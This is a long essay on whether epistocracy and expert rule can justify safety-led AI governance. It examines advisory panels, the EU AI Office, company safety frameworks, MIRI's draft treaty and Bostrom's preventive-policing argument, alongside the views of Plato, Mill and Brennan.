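# Epistocracy and expert rule as models for AI settlements led by safety concerns

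## What does it mean for experts to rule, and what is an AI settlement?

Epistocracy is a system that gives some people more political power than others on the ground that they know more or judge better. The idea goes back at least to Plato, and few political philosophers accept it, though many admit that it is hard to refute. It has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have some reason to want those who best understand the danger to make the decisions about it. Those might be researchers in AI safety (the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm), technical officials in government, or an international body with its own scientific staff. Some terms need defining before asking whether the arguments for epistocracy can justify giving such people lasting control, because philosophers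 use several ordinary words, including "authority" and "legitimacy", in a narrow sense.

### Epistocracy and its neighbours

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund formed the word "epistocracy" from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge, to name government by "the knowers". Caleb Crain credits him with the coinage in the New Yorker essay *The Case Against Democracy*, and notes that Estlund considered himself an opponent of the idea. Estlund granted that some citizens have better judgement than others about what a state ought to do, including on moral questions, and that they would act on it in good faith. He denied only that anyone can use this superiority to justify unequal power.

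The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks epistocracy might well outperform democracy in practice. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he defines a regime as epistocratic to the extent that it formally distributes political power according to competence, skill and the good faith to act on that skill. Because the distribution must be formal, influence alone doesn't count. A well-read citizen who persuades her neighbours has more influence than they do, but she still has one vote. Epistocracy is also a matter of degree under this definition, so a mostly democratic state can have an epistocratic part.

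In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) identifies two features that can distinguish an epistocracy from a democracy: citizens lack an equal say in choosing the rulers, and the rulers are not accountable to the whole population. An epistocracy also needs some way of selecting people for wisdom or expertise; otherwise it would be just another undemocratic regime. His test case is a council proposed by Brennan, which any citizen could join by passing a competency exam and which could veto legislation. The public might vote on what the exam covers, but once in office the members would be largely unconstrained by public opinion.

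Technocracy is an older word for a related arrangement, in which technical specialists, usually appointed, make government policy. Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, traces the word to William H. Smyth, an American inventor who coined it in 1919 to mean rule by scientists and engineers. Economic planning boards had done well in the First World War, and the early technocrats concluded that engineers would manage resources better than businessmen or politicians. Their movement briefly attracted public interest during the Great Depression and then disappeared. Writers have since applied the word to bureaucrats, to elites in general and even to the belief that policy should be based on evidence. Moore finds that most of these uses involve power exercised through special knowledge or justified by it. One clear example is Mario Monti, an economist who was appointed to the Italian Senate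 and became prime minister without ever winning an election.

Epistocracy and technocracy overlap, and writers distinguish them in different ways. For Vandamme, technocracy reduces political issues to technical ones that experts can judge, while epistocracy is rule by those who are wisest both morally and technically. Brennan, in an interview with the website E-IR, describes technocracy as bands of experts manipulating the population to produce desirable social goals. He suspects that an epistocracy would have less technocracy, since well-informed people take civil rights and government failure seriously. In his view, an epistocracy could consist of ten million informed voters and hardly any technocrats.

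Ordinary reliance on expert advice is also different from expert rule. Angier (2013), in *The Technocratic Temptation*, points out that politicians already consult experts and defer to them, because no politician can master every specialism relevant to the job. If epistocracy asked for no more than this, he writes, its advocates would be "peddling banalities". Expert rule begins when politicians lose the power to reject what experts recommend. A health minister who follows her scientists' recommendations nine times out of ten is still making every decision herself, because she can reject any of them.

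Delegation by an elected body is harder to classify. When a parliament hands interest rates to a committee of economists, the economists decide, but parliament chose to delegate that power and can take it back. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that representative democracy is itself epistocratic when its designers get it right, because elections can put a particularly competent subset of citizens in charge and leave them considerable leeway. They conclude that Brennan is wrong to present democracy and epistocracy as alternatives. A definition of epistocracy that covers every elected parliament may be too broad to be useful. But their argument does show that unequal power alone doesn't make a system epistocratic. Estlund would agree, since he is not sure he wants to reject the extra power of legislators, appointed officials and judges. He objects to power that rests on a comparison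 between wiser and less wise citizens.

### A treaty with a technical board

An AI settlement is a lasting arrangement that determines who may build, control or stop advanced AI, and on what terms. It is safety-led if its main stated purpose is to prevent catastrophe from AI. Governments and researchers have set up bodies and made proposals of this kind, but an invented case is easier to analyze.

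Suppose that most of the world's governments sign a treaty on AI training, the process in which a developer adjusts a model on large amounts of data until it acquires its abilities. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations that training takes, and the treaty caps that number for every company, university and army. Requests for exceptions soon arrive. A laboratory wants to train a larger model to design drugs, and a government says that it needs one to defend its power grid. The signatories do not want to vote on every request, so they create a technical board of fifteen specialists, whom governments appoint for their knowledge of AI and its dangers. The board approves or rejects each request, and no court or assembly hears appeals.

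The board's power to grant exceptions is modest only if the cap, which the governments set themselves, is high enough for the most capable systems. If it is lower, each of those systems needs an exception, and the board decides whether it gets built and who owns it. These decisions also require choosing between goals, as when the board weighs the value of a new drug against a small chance of disaster. A board that makes such choices because its members are supposedly better at judging them is epistocratic in Vandamme's sense, whatever it is called.

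### Being right and being entitled to decide

Brennan's sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but that does not entitle her to force him to eat it. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and Brennan, despite his disagreements with Estlund, accepts that it is a mistake.

She lacks authority, a right to give directives that others have a duty to obey. A body has legitimacy if it is morally permissible for it to make and enforce binding decisions. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch restates Estlund's version, which also requires that the state's commands be permissible because of the process that produced them, so good results are not enough. A board that reached excellent decisions by drawing lots, or by taking bribes from people who happened to be right, would not be legitimate in this sense.

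Legitimacy and authority are separate questions. Suppose the technical board refuses a company's request, the company starts training anyway, and inspectors seal its data centre. Legitimacy concerns whether the inspectors may do that, and authority concerns whether the company's engineers had a duty to stop simply because the board told them to. Somebody could think the seal permissible, as it is permissible to restrain a man who is about to set fire to a house, and still deny that the board's order creates any duty. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of authority (morally justified coercion, the capacity to impose duties, and a right to rule), and the first is close to what Estlund means by legitimacy.

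Consent, meaning free and informed agreement to be bound, can give experts authority that expertise alone does not. If Brennan checked into a clinic and agreed to eat only what the dietitian served, she would gain authority over his meals, which he could end by leaving. States cannot get consent of that kind from everyone under their laws. Estlund therefore uses a weaker general acceptability requirement, under which rulers must be able to justify their power in terms that no reasonable (he prefers "qualified") point of view rejects. A mistaken objection can still count, but objecting that the arrangement fails to make you king is disqualifying.

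The dietitian example fits the treaty imperfectly, because what Brennan eats is mostly his own affair, while a dangerous model could harm people who had no part in building it. The example shows that knowing better does not by itself entitle someone to decide for others, but it leaves open what else might.

### How much power the experts hold

"Expert rule" can mean anything from an advisory panel to a group of professors ruling by force, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides have opposite ends of that range in mind.

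| Step | What the experts can do | Familiar example | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Report and recommend | A government's chief scientific adviser | The minister, by ignoring the advice |
| Set the agenda | Choose which proposals others vote on | The European Commission, which drafts European Union laws | The legislators, by voting no |
| Decide under a revocable mandate | Make binding decisions on a defined task | A central bank that sets interest rates | Whoever wrote the mandate, by changing it |
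| Hold a veto | Block what others have decided | A constitutional court that strikes down a statute | Usually a large majority, by amending the constitution |
| Rule without recall | Make binding decisions and stay in office regardless | Plato's philosopher-kings, an imagined case | Nobody |

Real institutions fit the steps loosely. The European Commission proposes laws, but it also takes binding decisions, for instance in competition cases. Courts are also hard to place. Brennan thinks that a veto for his council would be essentially the same as judicial review, so anyone who accepts judicial review should accept the veto. Vandamme replies that judges must justify their rulings by reference to rights the community has already recognised, and that their standing comes from knowing constitutional law. Members of an epistocratic council could strike down a law for any reason, based on their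 supposedly better judgement.

The third step covers the most variation, because a mandate can be tight or loose. On 26 July 2012, in the middle of the financial crisis, Mario Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank (ECB), announced in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, "within our mandate". According to *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, the remark was decisive in saving the currency. The markets calmed at once, and in 2015 the bank began buying 60 to 80 billion euros of government bonds and other assets a month. The bank itself made the initial judgment that all this lay within its mandate. Revoking that mandate would also be slow, because it is set in a treaty that the member states can amend only unanimously. An AI board created by treaty might well also be the first judge of its own mandate, and have a mandate that is slow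 to revoke.

Vandamme treats unelected bodies that answer to elected ones as border cases of epistocracy. Some people call them democratic, because their legitimacy comes indirectly from a body that voters authorised. Others, using a wider definition of epistocracy, count central banks and the European Commission as epistocratic institutions inside more or less democratic arrangements. According to Brookings' *Balancing the Technocrats*, observers often view the International Monetary Fund, the Commission and the ECB as technocratic, and the keenest defenders of such regulators would have "Platonic Guardians" run the economy whatever the voters think. Lord (2018), in *No Epistocracy without Representation?*, makes the ECB harder to classify. The case for an independent bank came to include claims about representation, the bank entered into a regular monetary dialogue with the European Parliament,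 and it later gained some means of discussing with parliaments how it should act in emergencies. If Brennan is right that epistocracy comes in degrees, the dispute is partly about words, and a more useful question about any expert body is who can stop it and how hard that would be.

The technical board's place on the scale depends on how easily signatories can dismiss its members or change its instructions. Its refusals work like a court's veto, except that they block developers rather than legislators. If a majority of signatories could dismiss its members or rewrite its instructions, the board would resemble a central bank with an ordinary statute. If the members served for life and any amendment needed unanimity, it would come close to ruling without recall on its one subject. Vandamme holds that the danger of misrule grows with an expert body's power, so the clauses on dismissal and amendment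 may matter more than the clause that sets the cap.

### From one state to the whole world

The classic literature on epistocracy is about a single state with citizens, elections and courts, which is a different setting from an AI settlement. Brennan lists five forms, all of which presuppose such a state: restricting the vote to competent citizens; giving extra votes to the better informed, as John Stuart Mill proposed; choosing a few thousand citizens by lottery, who may vote once they have done some training; letting experts veto laws; and letting everybody vote but weighting each vote by the voter's score on a quiz. The expert veto checks a legislature, and the other four change who can vote or how much each vote counts. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent rule and that universal suffrage violates it, which is a claim by citizens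 about their fellow voters.

An AI settlement could bind the whole world, including people whose governments never signed it, if the signatories enforced the cap against everyone. The moral question remains at that scale. The entry *Legitimacy* in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy applies the standard to states, international agencies and municipalities alike. But the question becomes harder to answer. Governments can consent to a treaty on their people's behalf, but many governments do not answer to their people, and dissenters cannot escape a worldwide rule by moving elsewhere. Brennan himself expects epistocracy to work best where democracy works best, and to do worse in countries with a poor constitutional culture or little trust between citizens. A worldwide board would have to operate in both kinds of country.

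The board and a domestic epistocracy also differ in what they replace, and in this respect the board looks better. Restricting the suffrage takes away a vote that people already have, whereas there is no world electorate for the board to displace. A farmer in Bolivia has no vote today on what a laboratory in California trains. Without the board, the laboratories and the more powerful governments would settle that among themselves.

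## Which plans for advanced AI give experts the power to decide?

Most experts with an official role in AI today write reports. Some work for regulators that can fine companies, and some sit on boards that companies set up for themselves. The expert bodies with the widest powers exist only as proposals. Where each of these falls between advice and rule depends on who appoints the experts, what they may decide, whom their decisions bind, and who can overrule or dismiss them.

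### Panels that advise governments

In November 2023, governments attending an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated a series of reports on the scientific evidence about general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. The British government commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content.

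Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report* through an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations (UN), the European Union (EU) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member. Some nominees are officials and others are academics. The UK Government lists Canada's nominee as the country's Chief Science Advisor and Brazil's as a professor at the University of São Paulo. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorses any particular policy. The report's focus on risks and ways of reducing them may affect what ministers discuss, but no government has to act on the findings.

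In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN describes as the first global scientific body on the subject. The panel must publish an annual assessment of existing research. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN agencies and offices reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them for three years, to February 2029. They serve in a personal capacity, so their governments cannot instruct them.

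The selection of the UN's AI panel was contentious, even though the panel's task is modest. The UN's press release, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported having a panel, but objected that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a senior role at a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without voting against the other 39. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the list as balanced by region and gender, and it includes two experts from the United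 States.

### Regulators and testing institutes

The EU has given officials binding powers over AI companies. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through a department called the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, including laboratories in California and Hangzhou.

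Independent scientists have a smaller role in this than civil servants. A scientific panel appointed by the Commission can formally alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, but officials decide whether to investigate. The Act presumes that a model needs the strictest supervision once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that threshold unless the Parliament or the member states block the change. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, and the Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign. On the scale of expert power, the AI Office decides under a revocable mandate, much as a central bank does, though companies have more ways to appeal.

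National AI security institutes have technical staff but few legal powers. Britain's institute, which is part of a government department, tests models before their release, but companies give it access voluntarily. In June 2026 the US president ordered a similar voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before the public gets them, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In both countries the testers can warn a company but cannot forbid it to release a model.

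Some American states have tried to use outside experts without creating a testing agency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars for a violation. But the developer chooses the assessor, and the Act gives an assessor who finds a problem no power to stop the model.

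### Experts inside the companies

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and argues that, in practice, companies' own voluntary commitments govern the most capable systems. That is less true in Europe now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act, but it is still fairly accurate for much of the world. Rost also finds that legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions that affect them come under strain more consistently across his cases than the ability to correct an AI system. He made all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

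The best-known commitments are safety thresholds. A company names certain abilities, such as giving real help to somebody making a biological weapon, and promises stricter precautions if a model acquires them, though it can rewrite the thresholds. Its own specialists do most of the testing. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, and the company's leadership decided whether to accept them. The specialists resemble a government's scientific advisers, except that the people they advise answer to a board of directors instead of an electorate.

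The AI company Anthropic has given outsiders some control over its board through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic and with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The company picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. They can appoint and remove some of the company's directors, a share that was to grow to a majority over time. They cannot approve or block a model themselves, so their power depends on what those directors do. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

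In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators might learn more than outside testers because they would be present while a model was still in development. How they can use that knowledge depends on what the companies let them see and publish, and the pledges alone give them no right to halt anything.

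President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and must make sure the problems they find are fixed.

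Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards among themselves, an approach Trump called "self-policing". On 3 December 2026 officials met the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor. Any power to act on the auditor's findings belongs to the committee and the executives, and the arrangement did not need approval from Congress or voters.

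### A treaty that would cap training

The proposal that most resembles the treaty board imagined in the previous section comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans until it can be done safely. They think that could take decades. They offer the treaty as an example for governments to negotiate over and accept that the political will for it does not exist today. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduces an earlier sketch, includes the disclaimer "We are not policy experts".

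The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times the proposed limit, so the ban would cover models of a size that companies already train. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and could train freely below that. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they set the limits low.

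A Coalition Technical Body would run the system. Governments would have to report each supervised training run to it in advance, with all the code and data, and the body could refuse a run if it did not get enough access to the data. Developers could use only techniques on its approved list. During training, the body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, and the pause would last until the body judged it safe to continue. It could also permit runs above the cap for purposes such as medicine or safety testing. One division, staffed by representatives of the signatories, would define and update the categories of AI research that signatories must monitor or prohibit.

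If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the body, could immediately change the training limits, the size of computer cluster that needs supervision, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

That council would initially have two members, the United States and China. It would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss him or her earlier. Its decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. Inspectors from both countries would also have to give written approval on site before any supervised run began. The experts would therefore work under close political control, but only by two governments. It is unclear whether vetoing a refusal would grant the developer's request, because the clause does not specify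 what happens to the request after a veto.

Everyone else would find the arrangement much harder to change. Other signatories could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and any amendments the two members agreed on would take effect for all. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After leaving, it would still be exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities.

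Any signatory, rather than the technical body, could launch such a strike on credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence. It would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and the council would review the strike afterwards. But the draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an official who lowered a limit would also widen the grounds on which states could use force. That is more power than the word "technical" suggests, even if the lower limit lasts only thirty days without the council's approval.

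Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. Since the treaty has no end date, the rule also lets either the United States or China keep the limits in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues leave open the conditions for lifting the restrictions, but suggest that these might include a years-long record of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *New Report* disputes the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan, arguing that it creates a governing body able to change the regulations. The body does have that power, but the decision to exit is left to the judgement of the two governments.

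In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), none of the treaty's fifteen articles covers ratification or a public vote. Signatories would presumably follow their own procedures. In the United States, a treaty normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. MIRI imagines adoption in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese commitment and some exchange of information. It mentions a surge of popular support as one thing that might prompt governments to act, but the treaty does not depend on it.

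### A single project and a watched world

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across nearly all mental tasks. Member states would jointly support the consortium, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though narrow AI systems built for particular uses could continue. The proposal does not address the moratorium's political feasibility or the legislation it would need, so it leaves open how the public would approve the plan.

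A consortium of this kind would give its scientists more power than a licensing board has. A board can block other people's projects, but the consortium's staff would also choose what to build, and no rival laboratory could show that they had chosen badly. Member governments would presumably appoint the leadership, but they might struggle to overrule it when the only people with experience of the most advanced systems worked for the consortium. MIRI's team rejects a joint project for now because it thinks nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align such systems. However, it lists a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the ban it proposes.

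The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more sweeping argument for preventive power, though it concerns technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to release nuclear energy, so that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would have done so before ordinary policing could stop them.

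Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone rejects, countries cannot reliably solve global problems that require all of them to cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people will always be willing to cause destruction. Bostrom considers four ways to avoid this devastation. Societies could restrict dangerous research or try to change the distribution of people's motives, but he doubts that either would be enough. The other two are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance.

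He illustrates what the policing might involve with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and a human officer reviews anything it flags and can send police to intervene. He estimates that this would cost less than one per cent of world output. AI's main role in the scenario is to make so much surveillance affordable.

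Bostrom does not recommend building the system now. He argues that surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of black ball, and that this counts more strongly in their favour the more likely his hypothesis is to be true. He acknowledges that the same powers could sustain a despotic regime. The paper is a philosophical argument and includes no ratification procedure, and Bostrom says little about who would appoint or remove the officers. Somebody would have to decide which experiments the software should flag and which technologies count as black balls, and those decisions would bind everyone on earth. People with technical knowledge would probably make them, whatever their formal title.

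### How much of this is power?

In public institutions, the AI experts whom governments appoint mostly advise. Neither the two international panels nor the testing institutes can issue binding orders. The EU can force a company to act, but the officials who do so get their power from a statute, much as tax inspectors do, and their decisions can be appealed. The AI Office is therefore at most a borderline case of epistocracy. Advice can carry great weight if governments habitually follow it, but the American vote against the UN panel suggests that a powerful government feels free to disregard experts it did not want.

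Experts inside the companies are closer to the most important decisions. Their judgements about thresholds can affect whether a company releases its most capable model, and the public has no say over them or over the executives who may overrule them. But final power still comes mainly from owning the model. The company can rewrite its thresholds or replace its auditor, and Anthropic's stockholders can alter its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is the clearest existing case of outsiders holding formal power partly because of what they know, and it covers only one company.

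Expert rule in the strong sense therefore appears only in the proposals, and even there MIRI's technical body would answer to Washington and Beijing. That would make little practical difference to countries outside the council, such as Brazil or Kenya. Their governments could not dismiss the Director-General, amend the limits or leave on their old terms, so the technical body would come close to ruling them without their being able to remove it.

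## What is the case for giving experts that power?

People who want a technical body to control advanced AI share Plato's view that some decisions require skill and that people with that skill should make them, though they rarely cite him. John Stuart Mill and Jason Brennan have defended milder versions that leave more power with everyone else.

### Ruling as a craft

In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than his crew but a little deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about navigation. The sailors all want the helm, though none of them has learned to steer, and they are ready to kill anyone who says steering can be learned. They drug the captain, seize the ship and help themselves to the stores. A true pilot would have to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, and this crew would call him a useless star-gazer. Socrates holds that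 the pilot should steer "whether other people like or not", and that he should not have to beg for the job, since sick people go to the doctor's door.

Readers of Plato's ship analogy usually take the captain to represent the people and the sailors to represent their politicians. Few people have the skill to steer, and everyone aboard is safer when a skilled person does it, so a skilled person should steer. Plato thought the same was true of governing.

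He goes further in *Statesman* (Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation). The speakers agree that a city of a thousand men could not produce fifty first-rate players of draughts, a board game, and would produce even fewer masters of ruling, which is harder. Anyone who does master it rules rightly, whether or not the subjects are willing and whether or not there are written laws. Likewise, doctors who cut and burn patients against their will are still doctors, so long as they make the patients healthier.

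In Plato's *Statesman*, one speaker objects to government without laws. The other asks him to imagine a doctor who leaves his patients written instructions before a long journey, comes home early and finds that a change in the weather calls for different treatment. It would be ridiculous for the doctor to stick to his old instructions. Laws have the same defect as the instructions, because a legislator can only write rules that suit most people most of the time. A milder form of this reasoning supports the clause in MIRI's draft treaty that would let an official change the limits on AI training at once and seek approval afterwards. A limit that was sensible when governments signed the treaty may be wrong after a few years of better techniques.

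Plato thought rulers needed good character as well as skill. The rulers in *The Republic* must love truth, care little for money and be incapable of injustice, and Socrates warns that the most gifted people turn out worst when they are badly educated. Brennan, writing on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, agrees with Plato that such rulers would be better than democracy and with Aristotle that none are available. He adds that an office with that much discretion would attract people who wanted to abuse it.

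### Mill's extra votes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill kept Plato's premise that some people judge better than others but rejected rule by a few. He wanted almost every adult to have a vote, and the better educated to have two or more. Because most voters would be manual labourers, he thought equal voting might leave the general level of political intelligence too low and would let a single class pass laws for its own benefit.

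Mill held that a person may follow his own opinion in a matter that concerns only him, however much wiser somebody else is. When two people share a concern and disagree, one of them has to give way, and Mill asked whether it is more unjust for the better judgement to yield to the worse or the reverse. Dangerous AI is a shared concern, unlike the diet in Brennan's dietitian example.

Extra votes for the educated also leave everyone else with some say. Mill thought that people rightly feel insulted when they have no voice, but that only a fool resents the idea that others understand a subject better. He rejected wealth as a qualification, except as a stopgap, and suggested using occupation, university degrees and voluntary examinations open to the poorest person. He insisted that the educated must never have enough extra votes to outweigh everyone else, because they would then pass laws that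 favoured their own class.

Many interpreters have read Mill's plural voting scheme as a temporary step toward equal suffrage. Miller, in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015), argues that Mill meant it to last indefinitely. The text supports him, since Mill calls equal voting wrong in principle and thinks it harmful for a constitution to declare that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, defends a modern version in which the vote is as widespread as possible and weighted by competence.

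Mill gives less support to a board that nobody can overrule. He wrote that people with supreme power no longer need to give reasons and soon stop listening to criticism. He thought the best position for any group was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

### Brennan's juries

Brennan's argument starts from what people are entitled to refuse. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he imagines three juries that convict a defendant. One pays no attention to the trial, another reasons from wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and the last convicts him for being a Muslim. *Against Democracy* (2016) adds a jury that convicts because somebody bribed it. Nobody thinks the state should enforce such verdicts. Each wrongs the defendant even if he happens to be guilty, because the jury has gambled with his life.

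Brennan generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to forcibly alter their prospects significantly, when the body deciding is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decides in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury that botches one defendant's case treats that defendant unjustly even if it decided all its other cases carefully.

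Governments also impose momentous decisions by force, and in a democracy voters choose the government. An electorate that votes at random, or from wishful thinking or racism, therefore wrongs the people who must live under its choice, including children and the minority who voted responsibly. Brennan concludes that competent citizens should hold the vote, perhaps after passing an exam. He concedes that any exam would draw the line imperfectly and so do some injustice, as a voting age does when it excludes well-informed seventeen-year-olds. He considers this injustice much less serious than enforcing an incompetent jury's verdict.

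Brennan's case needs evidence that real electorates resemble the bad juries. In a 2016 Los Angeles Times opinion article, he cites sixty years of surveys in which the median American voter gets basic facts wrong, such as the unemployment rate and whether it is rising. Cardiff University's *Not so Ignorant After All* gives other examples but disputes what Brennan infers from them. Fewer than half of Americans can name a Supreme Court justice, and during the Cold War only a minority knew that the Soviet Union did not belong to NATO.

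Brennan attributes voters' ignorance to incentives rather than stupidity. Most people would learn basic economics for ten million dollars, he writes, but not for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of winning it, and a single vote is about as likely to matter. In *Democratic Ignorance, Elitism, and How I'm a Populist*, he also reports that voters vary widely in knowledge and that most vote for what they take to be the national good.

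Ignorance would matter less if voters' mistakes cancelled out. If a million people vote, 20,000 of them know which candidate is better, and the rest choose at random, the random votes will usually split to within about 2,000 of even, so the informed minority decides the election. But if the uninformed favour the worse candidate by 52 to 48, he leads by 39,200 among them and wins by 19,200. Brennan therefore relies on studies of bias. Bryan Caplan found that voters make systematic errors about economics. Scott Althaus estimated that Americans with the same demographic make-up but full political knowledge would have systematically different preferences. Andrew Healy found that voters punish politicians for bad weather.

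These findings do not lead everyone to epistocracy. The law professor Ilya Somin writes on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog on Reason magazine's website, that he and Caplan want to address political ignorance by limiting what government does, without giving an elite more power. Brennan himself admits that nobody knows how a voting exam would work in practice. He suggests trying it first in just one relatively honest American state, such as New Hampshire.

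### The argument applied to AI

The surveys are about voters, but an AI settlement would more often take decisions away from governments and companies.

1. Some questions about the risks of AI have correct answers.
2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. Mistakes about advanced AI could be irreversible.
4. Ordinary politics is too slow, or too much under the influence of interested parties, to decide well in time.
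5. Therefore, the people who know better should decide.

The claim that some questions have correct answers is the easiest to accept, because it requires only that there are matters of fact, such as whether a particular model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long dismissed such fears, but both sides treat this as a question of fact.

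Specialists know more about AI than the median voter, but governments can take their advice without giving up the decision. An expert board is worth having only if it would decide better than ministers who had listened to the same experts. It might do so because its members understood the evidence better or cared less about the next election. Its advantage would be greater on questions about existing systems, which specialists can test, than on questions about systems nobody has built.

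Nick Bostrom made the classic argument from irreversibility in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he argued that humanity cannot manage threats to its survival by trial and error, because it would not survive the error. He later applied the same idea to technology in general, comparing inventions to balls drawn from an urn, and Toby Ord develops it in *The Precipice* (2020). The case for expert rule depends on which mistakes are irreversible. If wrongly allowing a system could end civilisation while wrongly forbidding it would only cause some years of delay, a cautious board looks attractive. But in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and Ord includes a world locked into a terrible form of government. By these definitions, a board that never lifted its ban or that became a tyranny could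 cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

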